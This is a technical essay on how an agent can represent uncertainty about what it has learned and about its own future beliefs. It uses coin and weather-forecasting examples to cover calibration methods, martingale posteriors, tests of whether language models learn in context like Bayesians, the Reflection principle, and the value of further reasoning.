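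The evidence has other gaps, several of which Agolli acknowledges. The classifiers detected wrong answers, but the argument needs a signal of unsound reasoning, and good reasoning from bad inputs can produce a wrong answer. The classifiers also transferred poorly between datasets. Information that researchers extract from a model may not affect its behavior, although Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that the confidence of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, predicted whether it would keep its answer after contrary advice. A self-report that scores 0.74 contains some information about whether the answer is right, so the third premise, which requires the self-assessment to be cut off from the signal, may hold only partly.

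Agolli describes an experiment that would test the second and third premises together. Researchers would give a model a credible warning about its reasoning, then strengthen or suppress the internal signal while holding the warning fixed. If the premises hold, this should change which conclusions the model keeps but not its judgment of whether they are justified. Varying the evaluator's record while holding a strong signal fixed should change that judgment but not which conclusions the model keeps. The test would need cases where researchers already know whether the reasoning was sound, including sound reasoning that led to false conclusions. According to Agolli, no study has yet measured a signal of soundness in this sense.

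## Being uncertain about what one has learned from data

Vane could be certain of its credences, and right that its evidence supports them, and still have a lot to learn. Suppose two programs, Plumb and Waver, forecast the next flip of a coin, and both give heads a probability of 0.5. Plumb knows that the coin is fair, while Waver knows only that the coin's chance of landing heads on each flip is either 0.9 or 0.1, and considers the two equally likely.

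If one flip lands heads, Plumb's forecast stays at 0.5. Waver's credence in the 0.9 bias rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so its next forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Some of Waver's uncertainty was epistemic, meaning that more learning could remove it. The rest, and all of Plumb's, was aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the coin itself. Waver's extra uncertainty is about the coin, not its own credences, so the averaging that failed in the previous section is safe here, though the average alone doesn't show how much Waver has left to learn.

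### Dividing the uncertainty

Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is. For a probability *p* of heads it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

in bits. A forecast of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a forecast of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Both programs therefore start with 1 bit of uncertainty about the flip. If someone told Waver the bias, 0.47 bits would remain whichever bias it was. This expected entropy is the aleatoric part, and the other 0.53 bits are the epistemic part. In general, where *p̄* is the average of the candidate biases and E averages over them,

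H(*p̄*) = E[H(*p*)] + (H(*p̄*) − E[H(*p*)]).

The term in brackets is the mutual information between the flip and the bias. Learning the bias would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the flip, and seeing the flip removes the same amount of uncertainty about the bias. Waver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which bias the coin has. After one flip it is 0.9 confident in one of them, which leaves 0.47 bits. So the epistemic part is how much Waver expects to learn about the coin from the next flip.

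*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives a similar division from any proper scoring rule, so entropy isn't the only option. With the one-term Brier score, Waver's total uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The aleatoric part is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09, and the epistemic part is the variance of the candidate biases, which is 0.16. For the same beliefs, epistemic uncertainty makes up 53% of the total when measured by entropy and 64% when measured by the Brier score.

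### Why single outcomes do not reward honesty

The example stipulated Waver's belief about the bias, but a neural network would have to learn to output such a belief. Networks learn by minimising a loss, a number that scores each prediction against what happened. For ordinary forecasts, if the loss is a proper scoring rule, a forecaster minimises its expected loss by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded that no loss seems to give the same incentive for second-order distributions, which spread credence over candidate probabilities.

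The reason takes only a line of algebra. Let *Q* be what the learner believes about the bias, *R* the distribution it reports, and L(*R*, *y*) its loss when the outcome is *y*. By its own beliefs, its expected loss is

E[*p* L(*R*, heads) + (1 − *p*) L(*R*, tails)] = *p̄* L(*R*, heads) + (1 − *p̄*) L(*R*, tails).

The right-hand side depends on *Q* only through its average *p̄*. Plumb and Waver have the same average, so any report has the same expected loss for both. Therefore no loss can make "certainly fair" the uniquely best report for Plumb and "0.9 or 0.1" the uniquely best report for Waver.

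The theorems in the paper make the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, no loss is proper even in the weak sense that honesty is never worse than the alternatives. One of these conditions seems too loose, because a Brier score applied to *p̄* satisfies it and is proper in the weak sense. But that score ignores the spread of the report, so it gives the learner no reason to report the spread honestly, and the practical conclusion still holds.

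Many losses that do respond to the spread average an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. If the ordinary loss is the Brier score, this adds the variance of the report to the learner's loss, so Waver would do better to report a single point. Designers compensate with a penalty that pulls the report towards the uniform distribution. The width of the report then depends on the weight they chose for the penalty, and that weight has nothing to do with how much the learner knows.

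According to Bengs and colleagues, the problem arises because the learner reports a distribution over probabilities, while the loss compares that report with an outcome. Comparing it with observed probabilities would solve this, but nobody directly observes a probability such as a coin's bias. A Bayesian learner avoids the problem because it gets its distribution over probabilities from a prior and conditionalisation instead of a loss, but it then depends on having a suitable prior.

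### Predicting pairs

Two flips of the same coin are enough to tell the programs apart.

| | Two heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plumb** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Waver** | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Waver's 0.41 is the average of 0.9² and 0.1². It exceeds 0.25 by 0.16, which is the variance of the candidate biases. A forecast about pairs is an ordinary forecast with four possible outcomes, so ordinary proper scores apply to it, including log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Waver expects a log loss of 1.68 bits if it reports its own row and 2 bits if it reports Plumb's. Plumb expects 2 bits from its own row and 2.38 from Waver's, so both now have a reason to report honestly.

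Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. Their networks learn from pairs of independent answers to the same question, and can use one answer when predicting the other. The paper calls this cheating, since someone who knows the material gains nothing from a neighbour's answer. The amount of cheating gives the epistemic variance for any answer *y*:

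V(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × (*p*(*y* given that the other answer was *y*) − *p*(*y*)).

For heads, Waver gets 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, and Plumb gets 0.

The method's guarantee extends the idea of calibration. Ordinary calibration requires only that forecasts match frequencies, so a model that cannot distinguish heads-biased coins from tails-biased ones can forecast 0.5 for all of them and still be calibrated. Second-order calibration also requires the model to report correctly how much the true probabilities vary among the cases it treats alike. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model has this property exactly when its forecasts of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense. When such a model forecasts heads and reports a variance of at most 0.0005, the true probability is within 0.1 of the forecast in at least 95% of those cases.

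They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by more than fifty people. The task was to predict what fraction of people would choose each label. A harder version added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. One standard method they compared was an ensemble, which trains several networks and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. They also compared a simple method that treats all uncertainty as epistemic. The table gives each method's average estimate of its squared error and the actual figure, summed over the classes.

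| Method | Estimate | Actual | Estimate, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uncertainty epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its uncertainty estimate stayed the same. Networks that all miss the same thing can agree with each other and still be wrong.

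The method was less reliable on open-ended text. The same researchers trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, phrased in varied ways. Dividing the probability of a statement by its probability after cheating should give a confidence between 0 and 1, and this confidence was usually a sound basis for an upper limit on the rate of false statements. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, and in rare cases reached about 10,000, because the model was not perfectly calibrated over every possible pair of sentences.

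### Higher-order calibration

Pairs recover the average and the variance of a belief, but not its full shape. Suppose a third program gives credence 0.36 to a fair coin, 0.32 to a coin that always lands heads and 0.32 to one that always lands tails. Its average and variance match Waver's, so it makes the same forecasts about pairs. But its expected entropy is 0.36 bits instead of 0.47. We would need four flips to separate the two, since Waver gives four heads a probability of 0.328 and the other program gives them 0.3425. (Three flips would not help, because both beliefs are symmetrical.)

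Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, generalise from pairs to *k* independent labels for each input. A predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs for which it predicts the same mixture of probabilities, the true probabilities follow that mixture. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over those inputs. This requires no assumption about how the data arise. Training on *k* labels per input approximates higher-order calibration with an error that shrinks as 1/√*k*. Two labels per input are enough for the Brier-score version of the decomposition, which needs only the variance.

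The guarantee holds on average over a group of inputs, so it doesn't tell us the aleatoric uncertainty of any particular input. It also requires more than one label per input. In the paper's main example, a model gives a 50% chance that a patient's X-ray calls for a cast. Perhaps every scan with this forecast is ambiguous, or perhaps half clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't. One label per scan can't distinguish these cases, but adding a second doctor's independent label can, because the doctors would always agree about the clear scans. Repeated labels aren't available for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers. Labels from several doctors also measure disagreement between doctors, which may differ from uncertainty about the condition of the bone.

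### Parameters as missing data

Someone who saw an endless series of flips would know the coin's bias, because it is the long-run frequency of heads. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) bases a theory of inference on this observation, treating uncertainty about a parameter as uncertainty about the data one has not yet seen. A statistician then needs a rule for predicting the next observation from the previous ones instead of a prior over the parameter.

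Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four flips, and a rule forecasts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2), which is now 4/6. We can draw an imaginary flip with that probability, add it to the record, forecast again, and continue for thousands of flips. The frequency of heads will settle near some value, perhaps 0.58, and if we start again from the four real flips, it will settle near a different one. The distribution of these limits over many runs is called the martingale posterior. For this rule, it is exactly the belief about the coin's bias that a Bayesian would reach from a uniform prior. Waver's imaginary runs would settle at 0.9 half the time and at 0.1 the other half, while Plumb's would always settle at 0.5.

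The construction requires the rule to have the martingale property, which means that imaginary data must not change the forecast on average. Reflection places the same requirement on an agent's credences about its own future credences. In the example, an imaginary head would raise the forecast to 5/7 and an imaginary tail would lower it to 4/7, and 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the original forecast. A rule that gives heads probability 0.4 after a head and 0.6 after a tail, so that flips tend to alternate, lacks this property. After a head, its average next forecast is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 instead of 0.4. The martingale property also guarantees that the forecasts in each run converge.

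A stronger condition is exchangeability, under which the order of the observations doesn't matter. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as though a coin's bias were drawn from a prior and the coin then flipped repeatedly. So a program whose forecasts are exchangeable has an implied belief about the bias, even if it stores no such belief.

Martingale posteriors are useful for networks that output only predictions. TabPFN, for example, learns from many synthetic tables to predict the next entry of a new one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) points out that these networks give no uncertainty for quantities like averages, and uses imaginary data to supply it. *TabMGP* (2025) similarly builds a martingale posterior from TabPFN. Both methods rely on the network's predictions being close enough to coherent.

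### Testing language models

Language models can also learn from examples in their prompt without changing their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Several papers have proposed that this is approximately Bayesian inference. If it is, the model's predictions should have the martingale property on data whose order doesn't matter.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on models including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed the models 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, had them generate more flips, and compared the results with a Bayesian model's continuations. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the Bayesian model's 95% interval, although GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three biases. Departures were more common over 100 flips.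 On 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian model in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in ordinary language.

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a model sees more data. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident on small samples. Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

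These results rule out exact Bayesian inference, but long runs are a harsh test of approximate inference. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues kept most of their runs short for this reason. The failures on 50 generated numbers are therefore stronger evidence against approximate inference than the drift over 100 flips.

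Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models violate these conditions but ask how much this matters for prediction. They mixed a 1% uniform forecast into each model's predictions as a safeguard, then measured the extra log loss compared with a Bayesian forecaster. After 256 coin flips, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the raw frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

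This is good evidence that the models predict the next flip well, but weaker evidence about their epistemic uncertainty, since little remains to learn about a coin after 256 flips. Small errors also add up over a run. If the excess stayed at 0.02 bits per flip, it would total 1 bit after 50 flips, as much as Waver's entire initial uncertainty about the bias.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question many times in a row, with all earlier answers in view. In their main example, Llama's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then stabilised. Starting the list with answers the model had given independently reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

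The drift reduced Llama's accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 78% when it answered directly to 50% under repeated answering. Using five independent starting answers brought accuracy back to 78%. On the same questions, the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.107 for direct answers and 0.197 with the five starting answers, but 0.067 when the researchers combined those answers with fine-tuning.

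Coherence does not guarantee calibration. One model might give each of two answers probability 0.5 and then repeat its first choice forever, while another ignores its earlier answers and stays at 0.5. The first model's martingale posterior puts half its mass on 0 and half on 1, like the belief of someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails but not which. The second model's posterior puts all its mass on 0.5. Both models have the martingale property, so it cannot be used to determine which one represents its ignorance correctly. Unlike coin flips, repeated answers also provide no new evidence about the question. Kim and colleagues describe the stable probabilities as the model's true belief, but the experiment shows only that they are stable.

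### Disputes about the division

So far, the coin example has assumed that no one could learn more about a toss than the coin's bias. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance. Uncertainty that is aleatoric in one model can therefore be epistemic in another. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary between the two as a decision about where to stop refining the model, not a property of the world.

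*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also stresses that uncertainty can be due to ignorance without being reducible. Suppose someone draws a new coin for Waver before every flip, from a bag that holds equal numbers of coins with each bias. The current coin has a definite bias that Waver doesn't know, but no number of flips will help it work out the next coin's bias. If someone paints the two kinds of coin different colours, the same ignorance becomes easy to remove.

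*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently and for many different concepts. It proposes defining the relevant quantities from the decision someone has to make. The replies mostly keep the two terms but narrow them. *JUCAL* (2026) calls uncertainty epistemic if it should shrink with more training data of the same kind, and acknowledges that measuring new features can also reduce the aleatoric part. The scoring-rule approach chooses a measure of uncertainty to suit the task, which is why Waver's epistemic share can be 53% or 64%, depending on the measure.

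These replies seem adequate for most purposes. The division has a definite meaning once we fix the features the predictor can use, the data it could still receive, and the loss. Higher-order calibration then gives a way to test it. The objection still applies to people who report an epistemic percentage without stating those choices, but only to them.

A mistaken model is a more serious problem, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* treats doubt about the model itself as a third kind of uncertainty. Suppose the coin's true bias is 0.7, which Waver's prior excludes. Heads will outnumber tails, so Waver will become almost certain that the bias is 0.9. Its mutual information will fall towards zero, as if there were nothing left to learn. Someone who compared its forecasts with the results would soon notice that the coin was landing heads 70% of the time, not 90%, but Waver's own measure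 of epistemic uncertainty would not show the mistake.

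## Being uncertain about one's future beliefs and lines of reasoning

Waver forecasts its own future credences when it works out how much the next flip will teach it. It has credence 0.5 that the coin favours heads, and it knows that a head will raise this to 0.9 and a tail will lower it to 0.1. Waver considers the two outcomes equally likely, so its expected future credence is 0.5, the same as its current credence. This equality holds for any agent that is certain it will conditionalise on true evidence. It can fail for an agent that expects to forget things, take a drug or reason badly.

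### A tree of possible futures

We can draw an agent's possible futures as a tree. The tree forks wherever the agent might learn, conclude or do different things, and each branch has the probability the agent now gives to reaching it. Suppose Vane will read its barometer on Friday morning and check the wind on Friday night. The wind figures are invented, like Vane's other numbers.

| Barometer | Morning credence in rain | Wind | Probability of branch | Night credence in rain |
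|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.60 | West | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Falls | 0.60 | East | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Steady | 0.10 | West | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Steady | 0.10 | East | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Vane's credence on Thursday is 0.30. The average of its possible morning credences is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.30. The average of its possible night credences is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.05, which is also 0.30.

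To see why, let B stand for any of the things Vane might learn, exactly one of which is true. After learning B, a conditionalising agent has credence C₀(*q* | B) in a claim *q*, where C₀ is its credence function today. Averaging over everything it might learn gives

Σ C₀(B) × C₀(*q* | B) = Σ C₀(*q* and B) = C₀(*q*).

Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, requires more than a matching average. Where C₁ is the agent's credence function tomorrow, it says

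C₀(*q* | C₁(*q*) = *r*) = *r*.

This also follows from conditionalisation. The agent's credence in *q* given any B that would lead it to credence *r* in *q* is *r*. Its credence in *q* given that one of these B's is true is an average of those credences, so it is also *r*.

An agent's credence can equal the average of its possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, and still violate Reflection. Suppose a faulty Vane ignores its instruments and on Friday moves its credence in rain to 0.50 or 0.10 at random, with equal chances. The average is 0.30. Learning on Thursday that the Friday credence will be 0.50 would give Vane no evidence about the weather, so its credence should stay at 0.30, but Reflection requires 0.50.

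### Betting against one's future self

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument. Suppose Vane assigns probability 0.5 to a fault that would leave it with credence 0.90 in rain on Friday, and its credence in rain given the fault is still 0.30. A bookie who knows only what Vane knows can offer three bets, each of which Vane considers fair when offered.

1. On Thursday the bookie pays Vane $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. Vane refunds the $30 if its Friday credence turns out not to be 0.90.
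2. Also on Thursday, the bookie bets Vane $30 at even money that the Friday credence will not be 0.90.
3. If the Friday credence is 0.90, Vane buys the ticket back for $90.

Vane loses $30 whether or not the fault occurs. If it does, the bookie makes $60 on the ticket and loses $30 on the second bet. If it does not, the bookie gets the refund and wins $30 on the second bet.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that Vane's credences are incoherent. Briggs proposes checking whether the bets that Vane actually makes would lose money in every possible world, including worlds where Vane's credences are different. Suppose the fault does not occur, so Vane makes only the first two bets. In a world where the fault occurs and Saturday is dry, those same two bets would earn Vane $60. The bets therefore guarantee a loss only in combination with a fact about Vane's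 own beliefs. Briggs calls this self-doubt, meaning that one suspects oneself of incoherence, whether or not the suspicion is right.

If the fault does occur, Vane makes all three bets and, with these numbers, loses money in every world. But in that case Vane has failed to conditionalise. The Dutch book for conditionalisation exposes that failure, while the one for Reflection shows only that the agent expects to fail. This distinction seems right, because an agent with good evidence that it is about to malfunction should believe that it is, and a rule forbidding this belief would make the agent worse informed about itself.

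Van Fraassen (1995) later argued for Reflection without relying on Dutch books. He was replying to critics who had in mind cases like Ulysses, who knew the Sirens' song would disturb his judgment.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine a different kind of violation, in an agent that doesn't know its own credences. Someone will flip a fair coin and ring a bell if it lands heads. A program becomes certain of heads if it hears the bell but, like the alarm program described earlier, infers nothing from silence. Its credence in heads is 0.5 today, and its expected credence tomorrow is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Raising today's credence to 0.75 would raise tomorrow's expected credence to about 0.94. The two would match only if the program became certain of heads before the flip.

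A bookie can exploit this program too. Today he buys a ticket from it for $0.50 that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If the program still prices such tickets at $0.50 tomorrow, the coin must have landed tails, so he sells it two worthless tickets at that price and makes $0.50 overall. If the coin landed heads, he makes the same $0.50 by keeping his ticket. The program could protect itself by noticing its own price and inferring that the coin landed tails, but then its final credences would satisfy Reflection. So if the program is known to act reliably on its credences, the violation either disappears as soon as the program acts or costs it money. If random noise affects how credences turn into actions, the credence can no longer be inferred exactly from the price, and the violation can last.

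A bookie who must fix all his offers in advance cannot exploit the program. Zollman and Dorst connect this with a property they call Value. An agent values its future credences if, for every decision it might face, it would rather choose using them than choose now. The program has this property because tomorrow it will either know that the coin landed heads or be no worse informed than today. It could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the bell, but that would discard information. Reflection describes what happens when an agent learns well, so an agent that learns imperfectly may do worse by trying to satisfy it.

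### When one expects to get worse

Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it, Reflection requires you to be 0.99 confident now that you can fly. Ordinary forgetting also produces counterexamples. Suppose you are eating spaghetti tonight, but you know that in a year you will have forgotten this and will know only that you eat spaghetti on a tenth of evenings. Reflection then requires you to be only 0.1 confident now that you are eating spaghetti tonight.

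In an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, monks flip a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories with memories of the mountains. You are now on the mountain path, so the monks will not change your memories, yet when you arrive, your credence that you came by sea will be one half.

Briggs proves a restricted principle, Qualified Reflection, which applies only if you are certain that you will update according to your present conditional credences and that whatever you come to treat as evidence will be true. The proof also assumes that you know your present credences and that exactly one of your possible bodies of evidence will be true. All three examples violate at least one of the certainty conditions, so Qualified Reflection does not apply to them.

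Since almost nobody is certain of these things, Briggs adds a correction for expected error:

C₀(*q* | C₁(*q*) = *r*) = *r* − D.

D is the amount by which you expect *r* to exceed the credence that your future evidence would support. Suppose you are 90% sure that Persi, a persuasive magician, knows how a fair coin landed. You will fully believe his report, but if he doesn't know, he will guess. Given that he reports heads, the chance of heads is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, so D is 0.05 and your credence should be 0.95 instead of 1. For LSQ, subtracting D removes the drug's whole effect and leaves your credence in flying unchanged.

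The corrected principle holds for every agent that satisfies the probability rules, because D equals the difference between *r* and the credence on the left. It therefore cannot be used to determine how far to trust a future opinion. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is useful because it breaks a difficult quantity into parts that are easier to estimate.

Some people still resist Qualified Reflection because it can require an agent to lower her credence before contrary evidence arrives. Suppose a scientist in a small town thinks she has made a breakthrough, but knows that scientists in her position usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if she expects to respond correctly to true evidence that isn't misleading, then given that her credence will be 0.01, it should be 0.01 now. This seems right, because if she knows which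 way good evidence will move her, she already has some of the information it would provide.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues that your earlier self should defer to your later one if you regard the change between them as an improvement, such as learning, and that your later self should defer to your earlier one if you regard it as a deterioration, such as forgetting. Suppose you have forgotten when your dental appointment is and guess that it is on Wednesday. You can't coherently add that yesterday you were probably sure it was on Tuesday, because your opinion from before you forgot is better than your guess. A program could apply the same rule by consulting yesterday's log after its memory fails.

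The agent decides for itself which changes are improvements, so the rule will not help an agent that takes LSQ and considers its new beliefs an improvement. The rule also has to be limited to claims about the outside world. If an agent deferred to its earlier self about its own present credences, that earlier self would need to have known exactly how the agent's memory would fail.

Changes that combine losing and gaining evidence are harder to handle. Suppose Vane loses its barometer reading on Friday and then receives a satellite image. It should not fully defer to its Thursday-night credences, which were formed without the image, or to its present ones, which no longer reflect the reading. It should defer to the credences it would have had with both, but it may not be able to work them out. Spohn leaves this problem open.

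### Reflection and calibration

Calibration, the match between forecasts and frequencies, resembles Reflection. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) prove that the two have the same form for yes-or-no outcomes. They replace the agent's present credences in Reflection with the data distribution, the probabilities with which situations and outcomes actually occur together. Reflection then requires that the actual probability of rain, given a forecast of *r*, be *r*, which is the definition of calibration.

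The change of probability function matters because an agent that satisfies van Fraassen's version expects its future forecasts to be calibrated, but they may not be. Vane could satisfy Reflection on Thursday even if rain follows only 45% of its forecasts of 0.60. A perfectly calibrated program, in turn, might violate Reflection because it wrongly suspects that it has a fault. Derr and colleagues also say that calibration does not oblige the people who use a forecast to trust it.

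The result does show that an agent's track record is evidence that bears on Reflection. When Vane wonders how far to defer to its Friday forecasts, it can estimate D from the same track record that Roush's recalibration formula uses.

### Knowledge over time

Credences measure how strongly an agent expects each branch, but we can ask some questions about future belief using knowledge alone. Computer scientists do this with a logic they developed for distributed systems, where each processor sees only part of what is happening. A run is one complete history of the system, and a point is a run at a particular time. Points replace possible worlds, and the definition of knowledge stays the same.

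In a branching version, several runs can pass through the same state and then separate. The operator A means "on every branch from here" and E means "on some branch from here". These operators let us distinguish a future that is still open from one that is settled but unknown. For example, on Friday night every branch may already lead to rain without Vane knowing it.

Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi (2002), in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, give complete sets of axioms for several kinds of agent. Two of the axioms are especially relevant to learning. For agents that always know what time it is, with ○ meaning "at the next step", they are

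- perfect recall: K○*φ* → ○K*φ*
- no learning: ○K*φ* → K○*φ*

Perfect recall means that if an agent knows something will be true at the next step, then at that step it will know that it is true. An agent with perfect recall therefore never loses the ability to tell two histories apart. Van der Meyden (1994), in *Axioms for knowledge and time in distributed systems with perfect recall*, defines an agent as having perfect recall if its state always includes a record of all its previous states.

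Requiring perfect recall rules out both the forgotten spaghetti case and the Shangri-La case. In Shangri-La, you know which route you are taking while you are on the mountain path, but after you arrive you can no longer tell which one you took. Perfect recall fails even though your memories are intact, because you would have the same memories if you had come by sea.

Perfect recall also rules out most practical learning programs, which summarise their data instead of storing it all. Suppose a program keeps only the average of its pressure readings. After one reading, it can tell 990 from 1000. But if 1010 follows the 990, and another 1000 follows the 1000, both averages are 1000 and the program can no longer tell the two histories apart. If only the average matters for predicting rain, the program's forecasts are no worse for violating perfect recall.

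The no-learning axiom is the converse. If an agent will know at the next step that something is true, it must already know now that it will be true then. If the barometer falls, Vane will know on Friday that it fell, so the axiom would require Vane to know on Thursday that it was going to fall. Under this axiom, an agent can never come to distinguish two histories that it can't distinguish now. The axiom suits a program that follows a fixed schedule and takes no readings, but any agent that makes an informative observation violates it.

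If an agent knows the time and has perfect recall, the groups of histories it can't tell apart can only split into smaller groups. Conditionalising a single prior on these groups produces a tree like Vane's, so Reflection holds. LSQ does not fit the model. It would make an agent certain or nearly certain of something false without removing any information, whereas in this logic whatever an agent knows is true.

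### Branches that differ only in reasoning

Suppose someone offers Vane a bet that pays 1 if the millionth digit of π is even and −1 if it is odd. Vane's credence in "even" is 0.5, so the bet is worth 0. Vane has a quick routine that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Running it will move Vane's credence to 0.8 or 0.2, and Vane considers these equally likely.

At 0.8 the bet is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and Vane should accept it. At 0.2 the bet is worth −0.6, so Vane should decline and get 0. Before it runs the routine, Vane's prospects are therefore worth

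0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.

Thinking is worth 0.3, minus the penalty for running the routine. If that penalty is 0.1, the net gain is 0.2. Vane might then consider an exact calculation, which would tell it with certainty whether to accept and so bring its total expected value to 0.5. This adds another 0.2 from either 0.8 or 0.2, so Vane should continue only if the penalty for the exact calculation is less than 0.2.

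Thinking has this value only because it might change what Vane does. If Vane started at 0.8 and expected to move to 0.9 or 0.7, it would accept the bet in every case, so thinking would add nothing.

The calculation also relies on Reflection. Suppose the routine is overconfident, and the digit turns out to be even 60% of the time when Vane ends up at a credence of 0.8 and 40% of the time when it ends up at 0.2. Accepting the bet at a credence of 0.8 is then worth only 0.2, and running the routine is worth 0.1 instead of 0.3. A rationalising routine that always raised Vane's credence to 0.8 would make the bet appear to be worth 0.6 when its value was still 0. So Vane needs to estimate how often its conclusions will be right, as well as what they will be.

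Zollman and Dorst's property, Value, also applies here, though their examples involve new evidence. Like the program with the bell, a program that searches for a proof might become certain if it finds one but keep its old credence if it does not. This program violates Reflection because its credence can only go up, but it still does at least as well by searching first if the search uses no resources.

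### Credences about logical facts

The standard model allows none of these calculations about π. The millionth digit has the same parity in every possible world, so the probability rules require credence 1 or 0 in "even" from the start. Vane's tree would have only one branch, and thinking would have no value. The logic of knowledge over time has the same limitation.

Treating the routine's result as an ordinary event, like a barometer reading, does not avoid this problem if Vane knows its own code, because the code's output is then also a logical consequence of what Vane knows. An agent that knows all such consequences learns nothing by running the routine. Vane can put a value on thinking only if it can have credences between 0 and 1 in claims that are in fact logically settled.

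This seems to expose Vane to a Dutch book, since someone who knew the digit could beat it every time. Zollman and Dorst argue that a fair test gives the bookie the same limits as the agent. Beating an agent by solving problems it can't solve does not show its credences are irrational. Logical induction develops a related idea into a full theory of credences in mathematical claims, including theorems about when a reasoner can trust its future credences.

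The derivation of Reflection also needs more support here, because it assumed that Vane's credence in "even" was the sum of its credences in "even, and the routine prints *even*" and "even, and the routine prints *odd*". A limited reasoner can violate sums like this without noticing. Vane still has a good reason to want its current credence to match the average credence it expects to have after running the routine. If Vane trusts the routine and expects that running it would raise this credence to 0.7 on average, Vane can move to 0.7 now without running the routine.

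### The regress

Deciding whether to think about a question also takes time. Suppose Vane faces many questions, and thinking about each one takes time worth 0.1. Thinking brings a benefit of 0.3 on half of the questions and nothing on the rest. If Vane always thinks, it gains an average of 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 per question. If it first checks which kind of question it has, and thinks only when this is worthwhile, it gains an average of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.10, minus the value of the time spent checking. Checking first is therefore better only if that time is worth less than 0.05 per question.

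Vane could have spent the time this comparison took on the questions themselves. Deciding whether the comparison is worth the time also takes time, and so does deciding whether to make that decision, and so on without end. An agent that insisted on justifying every step of its reasoning before taking it could therefore never start reasoning.

The regress has to stop at some level where the agent acts without first deciding whether to deliberate. A designer can do the computationally intensive comparison of rules before the program runs, then give it a fixed rule such as "run the quick routine on any bet about digits". Or the program can learn from its past results which kinds of question are worth deliberating about. Both approaches can go wrong on an unusual question, and checking whether a question is unusual also takes time.

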